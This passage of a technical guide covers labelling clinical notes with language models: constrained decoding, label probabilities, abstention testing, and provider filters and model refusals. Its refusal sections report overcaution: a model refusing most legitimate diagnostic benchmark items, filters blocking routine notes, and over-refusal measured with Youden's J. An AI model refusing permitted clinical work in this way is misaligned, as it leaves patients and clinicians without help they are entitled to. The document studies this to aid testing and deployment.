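Masking can also produce the wrong label when labels span several tokens, because the program masks one token at a time without accounting for what the model would have generated next. Suppose a patient is an emergency, and the model gives "urgent" a probability of 0.50 as its first token and "emergency" 0.30, with the other 0.20 on words that no label starts with. Without the mask, the model would nearly always follow "urgent" with "referral to the emergency department", and with "-clinician-review" only 10% of the time. But the mask permits only "-clinician-review"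 after "urgent", so the system returns urgent-clinician-review with a probability of 0.50 ÷ 0.80, or 62.5%, even though the unmasked model would probably have recommended emergency care. Short single-token codes, each defined in the prompt, avoid this problem because the model chooses the whole label in one step.

Constrained decoding does not always produce a valid answer. *LEAF*, a study of Traditional Chinese Medicine records, used it to make three models mark each of 35 symptoms as present, absent or not mentioned. Between 96% and 100% of the responses were valid JSON. In an early sample, one model sometimes wrapped its answer in code-block markers, which the constraint should have prevented. Constrained decoding also cannot complete an answer that reaches the token limit. Testers should therefore still run the parser and count the failures.

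Constrained decoding may be worthwhile for longer documents even if a prompt works most of the time. *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients* describes a system that explains cancer specialists' decisions to their patients. In pilot runs, a model that had to fill in a template changed headings, added sections and left out mandatory fields. The developers switched to constrained decoding, which fixed the structure, so clinicians had to review only the variable content.

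### Whether constraints reduce accuracy

Researchers disagree about whether constraints make models less accurate, and the disagreement is partly about what to compare. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that a constraint cannot lower the chance of a correct answer under certain conditions. The correct answer must be in the permitted set, and the prompt, the expected format and any reasoning before the answer must stay the same. Then:

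chance of the correct answer with masking = chance without masking ÷ Z

Z is the share of probability on permitted tokens, multiplied over the steps that lead to the correct answer. It is never more than 1, so dividing by it never lowers the correct answer's probability. In the allergy example, Z is 0.06, so if "yes" is correct, its probability rises from 4% to 67%.

The proof is sound, but it concerns strict accuracy, which counts unusable outputs as wrong. It doesn't limit how many wrong labels the constraint creates. In the triage example, the chance of the correct emergency label rises from 27% to 37.5%, while the chance of the wrong label rises from 5% to 62.5%. A hospital where someone reads every unusable output could easily be worse off with the constraint.

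Nguyen and colleagues had models join the last letters of several names. The models reasoned freely, and a second model then extracted the answer with or without a constraint. For six Qwen models, the constraint raised accuracy by 2.8 to 5.8 points. The researchers conclude that the losses others had reported come mainly from differences in prompts and formats.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) separates the same two factors but attributes the loss of accuracy to grammar enforcement rather than the prompt. Asking for JSON in the prompt changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points across three models. Enforcing it with a grammar lowered accuracy by a further 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b (a noisy estimate) and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B. One very low early score for Qwen had a different cause, a token limit that cut off the model's reasoning.

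A 25-point loss is too large to dismiss, but it is consistent with the proof if the constraint also interfered with the reasoning, which the proof holds fixed. *The Format Tax* (2026) supports this explanation. It reports that structured output lowered the accuracy of most open-weight models (those anyone can download), whether or not a constraint enforced the format. Letting a model reason freely before producing the structured answer recovered most of the loss. Recent closed models lost almost no accuracy.

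Developers can do this in two calls or one. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* describes a schema that contains both the reasoning steps and the final treatment plan, so that the model analyses the patient before it writes the plan. For a triage label, the equivalent is a "reasoning" field placed before the "label" field. If the label comes first, the explanation cannot influence it.

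*When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026), which tested small models on mathematics, found that even optimized constrained decoding slowed each response substantially and made some models less accurate. It proposes improving the prompt automatically over repeated rounds instead. That may suit a team that cannot control decoding, although a prompt cannot guarantee a valid answer.

Most of these tests used puzzles, mathematics or synthetic tasks, so they don't show how much accuracy a given clinical system would lose. A triage label may need less reasoning than a competition problem. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that the result depends on the combination of model, prompt, decoding method, schema and validator, so changing any one of them requires a new test. A team can run its own test set with and without the constraint and compare strict accuracy. It should also compare accuracy on the notes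 that received a valid label both times, as Zahran and colleagues did with their two prompts. If accuracy falls on those notes, the constraint has changed the model's choice of labels as well as their format.

### Reading the label probabilities

Software can also skip the written answer and read the probability that the model assigns to each label. For a label of several tokens, it multiplies the probabilities of the tokens:

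probability of label = P(first token) × P(second token given the first) × …

In the triage example, this gives urgent-clinician-review 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.05 and emergency-referral 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27. Emergency-referral gets 84% of the two labels' combined probability, whereas masking one token at a time favored urgent-clinician-review.

Like a conventional classifier, this method always returns a valid label. Its advantage over masking is that the software can keep the total as well as the shares. For the allergy question, the total on "yes" and "no" was 0.06 for the first note and 0.96 for the second. For example, a rule that accepts a label only if the total exceeds 0.5 would send the first note to a person and accept the label for the second. Developers should choose the threshold on development notes, because a model's probabilities do not reliably measure how often it is right.

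The method needs more engineering than the others. "Yes", "yes" and "yes" with a space before it may be three different tokens, so the software has to add up their probabilities. Multiplying token probabilities penalizes labels that are several tokens long. Some hosted models return probabilities for only a few tokens, or for none, so the method is mostly limited to models that a team runs itself.

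Asking the model to write down a probability is simpler, but it produces a different number. In the depression study, Yang and colleagues counted a written probability of 50% or more as a positive screen. They ran the two best model and prompt combinations ten times on 2,258 other students. GPT's result changed at least once for 532 of them (24%), including all 47 whose median probability was within five points of the cut-off. Gemini's changed for only 34. The written probabilities were also too high. By the study's calibration figures for the main test, students GPT gave a 50% chance would have screened positive only about 28% of the time.

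A rating scale is another way to get a graded answer in valid form. Saha and Edgcomb had models score the evidence for self-harm from −3 to 3 and restate the score in words, such as "extremely present" for 3. A mismatch between the number and the words suggests that the score is unstable. The scale also lets a team move the threshold later, for example to miss fewer patients while accepting more false alarms.

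### Valid labels that are wrong

In the registry study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120b rarely gave answers outside the allowed codes, but their F1 scores for tumour grade, stage and side of the body were only around 0.8. The best models gave the exact date of diagnosis or treatment about 55% of the time, and a date within 30 days about 85% of the time. A date three weeks off passes every format check. It might be accurate enough for finding trial candidates, but not for the registry itself.

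*LLMs are not Zero-Shot Reasoners for Biomedical Information Extraction* (Nagar, Schlegel and colleagues, 2024), an early study of constrained decoding in medicine, had the same result in a more extreme form. It covered 14 classification datasets that included medical notes, scientific papers and tweets. The constraint ensured that every response contained a label, but the best of the three models, Llama-2-70B, had an average F1 of only 40%. Those models are now very old, and the study had no unconstrained comparison, so it cannot show whether the constraint helped or hurt. The researchers left out GPT-4 because they could not constrain a proprietary model. Doing so has since become easier. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) cites announcements of structured outputs for OpenAI's API in August 2024 and for Claude in December 2025.

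*Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) scores the structure and content of each answer separately. In five small models, constraints removed the structural failures but left content errors that depended on model size. Any test of a constrained system should also score the two separately, because if coverage reaches 100% and the number of correct labels hasn't changed, the system has only turned its unusable outputs into wrong ones.

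Some of those wrong labels occur because the list has no label that fits the text. One text in the FLARE study began "Tennessee is certainly leading the country in innovation", and the model answered "None" and "Not Applicable". All six permitted labels were kinds of manipulation, so the parser counted a sensible answer as a failure. Constraining the output to the list would have forced the model to label the text as manipulation. Zahran and colleagues also ruled out answers like "None" by telling the models in their prompts to choose the most probable label if a post was unclear.

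A closed list therefore needs an abstention option before anyone enforces it. Nguyen and colleagues' proof fails when the constraint excludes the correct answer, and for some notes the correct answer is that the note doesn't contain the information. Suppose that, in the allergy example, 0.80 of the 0.94 probability outside the list was on "Unable". With "Unable to determine" on the list, the answers left after masking have a total probability of 0.86, and the model abstains with a probability of 93% instead of answering "yes" with a probability of 67%.

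The option has to appear in the prompt as well as in the mask, with a definition of when to use it. A field may also need more than one such value. In the allergy example, a note that never mentions penicillin could get "not mentioned", as in LEAF. A note that records both a rash after penicillin and doubt that the drug caused it needs "cannot be determined" and probably a person to read it.

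## Refusals and blocked requests on legitimate clinical text

Constrained decoding controls what a model writes, so it cannot help when a provider's filter blocks a note before the model reads it. Ordinary clinical text can trigger these filters, and it can also lead the model itself to refuse.

Developers teach models to refuse by training them on harmful requests paired with refusals, and a model may learn to react to certain words as well as to harmful intent. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) report that after typical safety training, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, declined to explain how to blow up a balloon as well as how to blow up a house.

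Blocks come from the provider's filters. Microsoft's Azure service, which hosts OpenAI's models, filters hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Anthropic runs classifiers (smaller AI systems) that check for requests about hacking or dangerous biology, among other things.

Clinical notes are full of such material, as these invented but routine phrases show:

| Phrase in a note | Possible trigger |
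|---|---|
| "Stabbed in left flank by ex-partner" | Violence |
| "Took an overdose last night, regrets it now" | Self-harm |
| "Discharge since unprotected sex two weeks ago" | Sexual content |
| "Injects heroin daily, wants to start methadone" | Drugs |
| "Sputum grew drug-resistant tuberculosis" | Pathogens |

A filter that reacts mainly to vocabulary may treat the record of a stabbing like a threat to commit one. The triggering words can also be outside the note that the system is labelling. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the company's checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so one paragraph in an old letter could block a request about a sprained ankle.

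The log does not always show whether a classifier blocked the request or the model itself refused. Anthropic's stop reason "refusal" usually marks a block, but according to Anthropic's *fable 5 fallback billing guide*, it can also mark the model's own refusals. A separate field names the classifier's category, such as "bio". Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* says this field is empty when a refusal fits no named category. Testers can count responses with a named category as blocks and list those with an empty field separately.

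### Filters and refusals on hospital records

Three projects that used OpenAI's models through Azure ran into its filter.

Huang, Socrates and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying incarceration status in the electronic health record using large language models*, used GPT-4 to look for a history of incarceration in emergency department notes. A filter blocked 3 of the 200 notes in the test set, and the researchers left those notes out of the analysis. They chose not to delete the words that might have set off the filter, because those words could be evidence of incarceration.

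That was a good reason to leave the notes intact, but excluding the three blocked notes may have inflated GPT-4's sensitivity, which was 100% on the notes it answered. The error counts for the study's other models imply that about 112 of the 200 notes described a history of incarceration. If all three blocked notes were among them, GPT-4 found about 97% of the cases.

The filter blocked only three notes, so the true rate for such notes could be anywhere from 0.5% to 4.3%. The researchers drew their sample from 81,140 notes containing words such as "jail" or "handcuffs". At a rate of 1.5%, the filter would have blocked about 1,200 of them. Notes without those words would probably trigger the filter less often. The study is old, and both the models and the filters have changed since.

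Carenzo, Goldsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*, used GPT-4 to draft discharge summaries at a group of five London hospitals. The default filter also blocked prompts with language it classified as violent, so the team switched to a custom moderation setting on the hospitals' own connection to the model. Their description of the fix gives no block rate.

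The London prompts combined the relevant notes from a whole hospital stay, which probably made blocks more likely. Suppose each note has a 1.5% chance of setting off the filter, independently of the others. A stay with 40 notes then has a 45% chance of containing at least one that does. Filters may judge long texts differently from short ones, but a team that tests single notes and then deploys on whole records could still see many more blocks than it expected.

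In *UIC-AIHealth4All at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, Arvan, Haeri and colleagues (2026) recorded filter errors separately from refusals. They used GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in a competition to answer patients' questions from their hospital notes. In 11 cases, the filter made the service return nothing, not even an error message, and retries usually succeeded. In 8 others, all with sensitive clinical content, the model wrote a refusal. Their software corrected every formatting error by sending the model a description of the mistake, but this did not resolve the refusals. Generating several candidate answers helped somewhat, because one could succeed when another failed.

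Those eight cases do not give a refusal rate. Seven were among only 20 development cases, which the team ran about 35 times each while adjusting its system. A case that the model refused at least once in 35 runs may still have succeeded in most of them. The model refused only one test case, but the test cases had far fewer runs.

Filter errors may not clear on a retry. Anthropic warns that resending a refused request to the same Claude model usually brings another refusal. One automatic retry is reasonable, but after that the note should go elsewhere.

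### Most models seldom refuse medical questions

*HealMed* tested four models on 400 open-ended medical questions in each of nine languages. GPT-4o refused 0.44% of the time, GPT-5.4 0.06%, o4-mini 0.03%, and Gemini 3 Flash never. Of GPT-4o's 16 refusals, 14 were in Swahili (1.5% of questions) or Zulu (2%) and none were in English, so an English-only test would have missed them. GPT-5.4, a newer model, refused no questions in Swahili or Zulu.

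Refusal rates are also low for mental health. In *HealthBench-Psych*, Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran 20 models on 610 conversations about mental health, and 18 of the models never refused. Claude Opus 5 refused 10 conversations (1.6%), mostly questions about psychiatric drugs and requests from clinicians about patient care. One came from a psychiatrist who wanted a template for an evaluation note. Claude Fable 5 refused three, all about Alzheimer's disease and similar conditions.

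In the same study, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 sort 5,000 conversations by topic to find those about mental health. It repeatedly refused to label one, a question about how to prevent anthrax during an outbreak in rural Mongolia. The researchers had decided beforehand to send refused items to human reviewers, so the refusal caused almost no disruption.

### Claude Fable 5 on medical tests

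These low rates do not hold for every model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, at that point its most capable public model, in June 2026. In July, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, compared it with two older Claude models (Opus 4.6 and 4.8) and GPT-5. They used four text tests:

- MedQA has questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam.
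- PubMedQA asks yes, no or maybe questions about research abstracts.
- MedXpertQA has questions from specialist exams.
- RareBench lists a patient's signs and symptoms and asks for the ten likeliest diagnoses. The accuracy below counts only the first.

| Test | Refused by Fable 5 | Its accuracy, refusals counted as wrong | Its accuracy on answered items | Other three models, all items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
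| MedQA | 222 of 1,273 (17.4%) | 79.7% | 96.6% | 94.3% to 96.0% |
| PubMedQA | 200 of 1,000 (20.0%) | 65.0% | 81.3% | 71.7% to 76.6% |
| MedXpertQA | 305 of 2,450 (12.4%) | 57.7% | 66.1% | 50.5% to 54.6% |
| RareBench | 1,115 of 1,122 (99.4%) | 0.4% | 4 of 6 | 20.9% to 27.7% |

The other three models refused no more than 0.4% of the items on any of these tests. None of the tests uses real clinical notes, although RareBench resembles a task a hospital might want done.

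Basic science content seems to have triggered Fable 5's refusals on MedQA. Questions from Step 1 of the licensing exam, which covers subjects such as physiology and pharmacology, made up 92% of the refused questions but only 45% of the answered ones. Difficulty does not explain most of the refusals, because all three other models correctly answered 215 of the 258 questions that Fable 5 missed, counting refusals.

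Okonkwo and colleagues conclude that Fable 5 is at least as accurate as the other models when it answers. That is probably right for MedXpertQA, where it led even with refusals counted as wrong. The MedQA comparison is uneven because Fable 5's 96.6% excludes the 222 questions it refused, while the other models' scores include them. Fable 5 would have scored 97.2% if it had answered all of those correctly, and would have come last if it had got a quarter of them wrong. Scoring all four models only on the questions Fable 5 answered would have been fairer.

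On RareBench, Fable 5 gave only six answers that the researchers could score. The paper describes its accuracy of 0.36% as calculated on those six, but no number of correct answers out of six gives that percentage. The figure matches 4 correct answers out of all 1,122 cases.

The RareBench prompt described the model as a clinical decision support system assisting a specialist. To test whether this wording affected refusals, Okonkwo and colleagues reran the 1,115 refused cases with a neutral prompt that listed the symptoms and asked for the most likely diagnoses. Fable 5 answered 104 of them (9.3%) and refused the other 1,011. Its first diagnosis was correct in 39% of the cases it answered, but these may be easier than the cases it refused.

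The paper also breaks the refusals down by the collection that each case came from. It attributes these rates to the original prompt, but they can only describe the second run. Under the original prompt, Fable 5 refused all but seven cases, so it could not have answered half of the 82 cases in the HMS collection. The published percentages also convert into counts that add up to exactly 1,115 cases and 1,011 refusals:

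| Collection | Cases | Refused | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAMEDIS | 624 | 622 (99.7%) | 2 |
| LIRICAL | 369 | 315 (85.4%) | 54 |
| HMS | 82 | 40 (48.8%) | 42 |
| MME | 40 | 34 (85.0%) | 6 |
| All | 1,115 | 1,011 (90.7%) | 104 |

The neutral prompt recovered about half of the HMS cases, and almost all the answered ones that the researchers reviewed involved autoimmune diseases in adults. It recovered almost none of the RAMEDIS cases, and the refused ones they reviewed mostly involved severe inherited metabolic disorders in children. The researchers found no explanation that covered both this pattern and the one on MedQA. The collection a case comes from does not fully predict refusal either, since Fable 5 answered two LIRICAL cases of Marfan syndrome and refused a third.

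### Why the study saw no fallback

Anthropic's release documents described a *fallback*, in which an older model answers the requests that Fable 5's classifiers block. Okonkwo and colleagues found no sign of this fallback. All 1,945 refusals in their study, including those on image tests, listed Fable 5 as the responding model.

The researchers probably got blank responses because they used the API. According to Anthropic, its own apps switch models automatically when a request is blocked, but API customers have to set up this fallback themselves. Without it, a blocked request gets no answer, so a hospital that connects its own software to the model would get the same blanks unless its developers had set up the fallback.

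For *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions*, Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues (2026) typed 500 health questions into the Fable 5 app in June, during the model's first four days. The app sent 243 of them (48.6%) to Opus 4.8, and another 21 answers broke off partway. The fallback rate was 89% for questions about cancer and 26% for those about mental health, although the mental health figure comes from only 19 questions.

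Small differences in the questions seemed to matter. Fable 5 answered "Can high blood pressure cause blue lips?" but the app rerouted the same question about low blood pressure. It rerouted "Can you survive ovarian cancer?" but not "Does a lump mean cancer?" These questions were not controlled rewordings, so they do not show which words triggered the classifier. The researchers did not record Opus 4.8's answers, so 48.6% is the share of questions rerouted, and the share of people left without an answer may have been far lower.

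### Anthropic's reasons and its August update

Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The company's assessments had found that the model could significantly help someone trying to make a biological weapon. Harmful requests can also look like ordinary research, since making a live vaccine, for instance, involves growing the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic expected many false alarms but considered them better than risking a catastrophe or delaying the model for everyone by weeks or months.

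The argument is reasonable for a consumer app, where a capable older model still answers a blocked question. It is weaker for API customers who have not set up a fallback, because they get no answer. A list of symptoms from a child with a metabolic disorder also has little to do with weapons research. Constantin (2026) reports in *'Access versus catastrophe'* that there were enough false alarms for them to become a running joke among users.

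On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced that it had rewritten the classifier's rules and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's own tests, the update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products. Anthropic expects far fewer blocks on questions about symptoms and lab results, and more help for clinicians. The classifier still blocks requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, along with some harmless requests that fall within a safety margin.

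If the 85% reduction applied evenly, Fable 5's refusal rate would fall from 17.4% to about 2.6% on MedQA and from 99.4% to about 15% on RareBench. The reduction may well be uneven, because 85% is an average over all kinds of biology requests. The update reached Anthropic's platform first, with Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services to follow, so two hospitals using the same model in August could have had different classifiers.

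### Tests of later versions

No published study appears to have repeated the MedQA or RareBench tests since the update, on either Fable 5 or its successor, Fable 5.1, released on 1 September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* reports 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions, but this is probably the August figure repeated, not a further reduction.

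The closest thing to a later medical test is *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026), which covers Australian clinical policy rather than biology. It asked 28 models questions such as which medicines the government subsidises and when a child is due a vaccine. The answer form included an option to decline, which Fable 5 chose 0.7% of the time in July and Fable 5.1 never chose in September. Epstein could score all 137 of Fable 5.1's answers, so its true failure rate on such questions is probably below about 2%.

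The July result is informative because it predates the August update. Fable 5 answered nearly all of these policy questions in the same month that it refused a sixth of MedQA. A hospital might have had almost no trouble using it to check billing rules, even if it got almost no answers when using it to suggest diagnoses.

Tests outside medicine show that a newer version of a model can block fewer requests or more. On *GlobeBench* (2026), which tests how well models simulate environments in text, Fable 5 refused 80% of items and Fable 5.1 refused 41%, nearly always because of the classifier for hacking. On *EnigmaForge* (2026), which hides questions inside stories, a filter blocked Fable 5 on 206 of 600 attempts and Fable 5.1 on 585. Neither result is strong evidence about clinical notes, but a hospital that changes versions should rerun its whole test set, including the notes that the old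 version did not block.

### Why a refusal rate can misrank models

A model with a low refusal rate may be good at recognizing legitimate requests or may just answer everything. To distinguish the two, *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 141 research requests for help with protein design, rather than on clinical text. The requests came in sets of three that described the same task but involved different molecules: an ordinary human protein, a protein from a dangerous microbe, and either a toxin or a protein from a tightly controlled pathogen.

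Overall refusal rates ranged from below 1% to about 95%. To see whether the refusals fell on the riskier requests, the researchers used a measure called Youden's J:

J = share of high-risk requests refused − share of harmless requests refused

A J of 1 means that the model refuses every high-risk request and no harmless one. A J of 0 means that it refuses both equally often. Three invented models, each with equal numbers of harmless and high-risk requests, show what the overall rate misses:

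| Model | Harmless requests refused | High-risk requests refused | Overall refusal rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| B | 2% | 58% | 30% | 0.56 |
| C | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Models A and B have the same refusal rate, but only B distinguishes between the requests. Model C has the lowest refusal rate and would comply with any request from any user.

In the real test, Grok 4.20 had the highest J, at 0.79, but ranked only seventh by refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7's J was 65% lower than that of earlier versions. It was no better at catching high-risk requests, so it must have refused more of the harmless ones. On a separate set of 15 clearly harmful requests, three models each refused only 1 of 75 attempts, so their low refusal rates on the main test are not evidence of good judgement.

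J also has a weakness, because it falls when a model answers high-risk requests in the main test. Those requests had a legitimate research purpose, so answering some of them is not necessarily wrong.

Almost every input to a system that labels clinical notes is legitimate, including a note in which a patient threatens to hurt someone. Refusing a legitimate note is an error, so the refusal rate on these notes is an error rate. A chatbot that patients can use also receives requests it should decline, so its test set should include both kinds of request, with a separate refusal rate for each.

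Weidener and colleagues also found that the provider was a strong predictor of refusals. Nearly all of the Claude models' refusals had the same recorded reason, which the researchers take as a sign that the refusals came from Anthropic's service rather than the models' own reasoning. Testers should use the same service, account type and settings as the hospital will, because other ways of accessing the same model may have different filters.

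### Remedies that keep the safeguards in place

Some blocks result from the instructions rather than the note. Anthropic has a classifier that blocks attempts to copy a model's internal reasoning, and Anthropic lists a "reasoning" field in the requested JSON as a common cause of these blocks. Such a field helps some models reason before they choose a triage label, but it could cause blocks on recent Claude models. Anthropic recommends asking instead for a short explanation or the evidence behind the result.

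If the notes themselves set off the filter, the hospital can ask the provider for a setting approved for clinical use, as the London team did. It makes sense to relax only the category that is blocking the notes. An emergency department, for example, may need a more permissive setting for violence but not for hate. Testers can then rerun the blocked notes along with a sample of those that passed.

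Deleting the sensitive words is a poor way to avoid a refusal, because in a note about an overdose they are the information the system needs. Rewording the request is also unreliable. Okonkwo and colleagues warn that a simpler prompt will not help in about nine out of ten cases like theirs.

*Access programmes* give vetted users a less restrictive version of a model. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, for example, offers life-science professionals its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards. This could help a hospital laboratory or a research group, but a department that only wants to code discharge letters may find it easier to use a model that does not block them.

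#### Sending blocked notes to another model

Developers using Anthropic's API can accept the company's recommended fallback or name up to three models to try in order. A hospital should generally name models it has tested, since the recommended one can change. The hospital's data agreements also have to cover every model on the list, which matters most if the second model comes from another company.

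The published results suggest that a second model would answer most blocked requests. Adiniaev and colleagues put the same 500 health questions to Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model. It declined 95 of them but answered 218 of the 243 that the app had rerouted from Fable 5. In the mental health study by Flathers and colleagues, no conversation was refused by both Opus 5 and Fable 5, so each model could have answered the ones the other refused.

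The MedQA figures allow an estimate of accuracy with a fallback. Fable 5's 258 misses consisted of 222 refusals and 36 wrong answers. The other three models all answered 215 of the 258 correctly, and at most 36 of those were questions that Fable 5 got wrong, so at least 179 were refusals. Sending the refused questions to Opus 4.8 would therefore have added between 179 and 222 correct answers to Fable 5's 1,015:

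(1,015 + 179) ÷ 1,273 = 93.8%

(1,015 + 222) ÷ 1,273 = 97.2%

That is much better than 79.7%. But Opus 4.8 scored 95.0% when it answered every question itself, so the more complicated arrangement might not have been worth using.

A fallback also complicates testing. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that in June the testing firm Artificial Analysis counted the fallback model's answers as part of Fable 5's score, while Vals AI, another testing firm, published one score with those answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. A hospital needs the combined score to know how its system performs, and each model's own score to know what will happen if one of them changes.

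After a fallback, the API may send later requests in the same conversation straight to the second model for about an hour. Developers who put many patients' notes into one conversation could switch all of them to the second model without noticing, unless they log which model answered. The second model also needs spare capacity, because the API returns the original refusal if that model is overloaded.

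#### Sending them to a person

A person has to read any note that no approved model will process, and the hospital has to record that a block or refusal caused the failure. If a hospital processes 2,000 notes a day, a block rate of 1.5% leaves 30 for staff to read, but a rate of 17.4% leaves 348. The rate can change suddenly because a provider can change its classifier without changing the model's name, so the hospital should track the daily rate for each kind of note and set an alert for a sudden rise.

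#### Training with fewer false refusals

A hospital or company that trains its own model can try to reduce refusals during training. Kim and Kim trained four small open models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful requests with safe responses. In one version, each safe response began with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" and then gave reasons. In another, the response gave only the reasons.

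Leaving out the stock phrase made the models better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones. On two sets of harmless questions with alarming words, Llama-3.1-8B gave proper answers to 39% and 41% after the usual training, and to 71% and 60% after training on reasons alone. Training on reasons that named the specific danger in the request raised these rates to 80% and 72%.

Kim and Kim describe safety as comparable, which is roughly true, but on one of the two sets of harmful requests, the share that Llama-3.1-8B complied with rose from 2% to 6% with reasons alone. The models were small and the questions were not medical, so a team would have to repeat the comparison on its own notes and include some requests that the model should decline. This kind of training changes only the model's own refusals, not those from a filter that a provider runs around it.

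## Notes that do not settle the answer

Software can count blocked requests, but it cannot detect when a model labels a note that does not settle the question. To find these cases, testers need notes on which the model should abstain, along with similar notes that do have an answer.

### Four sources of ambiguity

Each of these invented notes leaves a question open for a different reason:

| Source of ambiguity | Note | Question | Right output |
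|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | "Cut arm, sore." | How urgent is it? | Ask how old the cut is and whether redness is spreading; abstain if there is nobody to ask |
| Conflicting entries | "No known allergies." Later: "Rash with penicillin, 2019." | Is there a penicillin allergy? | Report both entries |
| Uncertain or negated wording | "Probable pneumonia, no fever." | Does pneumonia get a code? | Follow the coding rule |
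| Abbreviation with several meanings | "History of MS." | Does the patient have multiple sclerosis? | Report both readings (multiple sclerosis and mitral stenosis) unless the rest of the record settles it |

If the task accepts only one label, the system can abstain and put both readings in a separate field for the reviewer.

Two of these problems arose in Kenya, where 16 primary care clinics gave their staff a tool that used GPT-4o to comment on clinical notes. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 of its responses from July to September 2024. The physicians found fabricated or inaccurate content in 50 responses (3.4%). In 14 of the 50, GPT-4o misidentified a drug or misread an acronym. For example, it read "FGC", which meant "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision".

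In another 8 responses, GPT-4o contradicted the note. One of those notes did not mention hydration, but GPT-4o reported no signs of dehydration. A further 8 responses misinterpreted a measurement. The physicians' comments on the other 20 were too brief to classify, so the true number of drug and acronym errors could be higher than 14.

"FGC" is ambiguous to an outsider, but staff at these clinics presumably knew what it meant. Abstaining would have been the wrong output, and a list of local abbreviations in the prompt might have prevented the error. GPT-4o is now old, and it was giving advice rather than choosing labels, so the 3.4% is weak evidence about current labelling systems. A newer model may still not know a clinic's own abbreviations unless someone supplies them. Missing information was probably common too, since the physicians rated 23% of the clinicians' original notes as totally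 inadequate or in need of significant improvement.

*Detecting Clinical Discrepancies in Health Coaching Agents* (2026) describes software that compares a patient's statements with the medical record. It labels each statement as agreeing with the record, contradicting it, clinically important but missing from it (a gap), or clinically irrelevant, and cites the entries involved. Separating contradictions from gaps is useful because a reviewer can resolve some contradictions by comparing two entries, but usually has to ask someone to fill a gap.

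Some apparent conflicts disappear once the dates are clear. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025) counts "no evidence of pneumonia" in a summary and "treated for pneumonia" in the record as a conflict. In a record that covers several months, both could be true at different times.

When a note's wording is uncertain, the correct code often depends more on a rule than on judgement. Under US coding guidelines, a diagnosis that is still "probable" when a patient leaves hospital generally gets the same code as a confirmed one, but a "probable" diagnosis at an outpatient visit does not. A model that abstained whenever the word appeared would send reviewers many cases that the rule already settles.

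### Testing abstention with paired items

A paired test gives the model two versions of an item that differ in one respect. Testers can make the second version by removing either the deciding fact or the correct option.

Deleting the fever, the redness and its spread from the note about the infected forearm would remove the facts that decide the answer. The note would then describe only a four-day-old cut in a man who can move his fingers, and the correct output would change from urgent-clinician-review to "cannot be determined". An item like this can stay in the test with abstention as its reference answer, as Ye and colleagues proposed for the unanswerable questions in MedCalc-Bench.

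Testers remove the correct option by replacing urgent-clinician-review in the label set with "none of the above" and leaving the note unchanged. The note still has enough information to determine how urgent the case is, but the label for that answer is gone. This version tests whether the model notices a missing label, which is a different skill from noticing missing information in the note.

The two answers together are more informative than either alone:

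| Complete note | Deciding fact removed | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label | Abstains | The model noticed that the fact was missing |
| Correct label | Same label | The model did not need the fact, or ignored its absence |
| Correct label | Different label | The model used the fact, then guessed without it |
| Abstains | Abstains | The model abstains too readily |

A clinician should check every shortened note, because the remaining facts may still support a label.

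### The two rates to report

Testers should report how often the system abstains when it should and how often it abstains when it should not:

warranted abstention rate = abstentions on unsettled notes ÷ all unsettled notes

unwarranted abstention rate = abstentions on settled notes ÷ all settled notes

Suppose a team tests 100 pairs and gets these results:

| | Abstained | Gave a label | Total |
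|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding fact removed | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Complete note | 8 | 92 | 100 |

The warranted rate is 60% and the unwarranted rate is 8%. If a system abstained on 60% of notes at random, both rates would be about 60%.

Unlike real clinical work, a paired test contains equal numbers of notes that settle the answer and notes that don't. If 5% of 10,000 real notes didn't settle the answer, this system would abstain on 300 of those 500 notes and on 760 of the remaining 9,500. Reviewers would receive 1,060 notes, only 28% of which needed review, and the system would still label the other 200 notes that don't settle the answer.

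### When the deciding fact is missing

Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, built a paired test from 2,007 multiple-choice medical exam questions, about half from MedQA and half from AMBOSS, a private question bank. GPT-4.1 mini listed the key facts in each question, chose the one most needed to reach the correct answer, and rewrote the question without it. The researchers then gave models both versions of each question, each with and without an added option to abstain.

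These are the abstention rates of some of the models on 705 MedQA questions, with no worked examples and no request to reason step by step:

| Model | Complete question | Deciding fact removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% |
| Phi-4 | 1.3% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.7% | 3.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 7.6% | 13.2% |
| Qwen3 14B | 22.2% | 27.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 38.2% | 48.9% |
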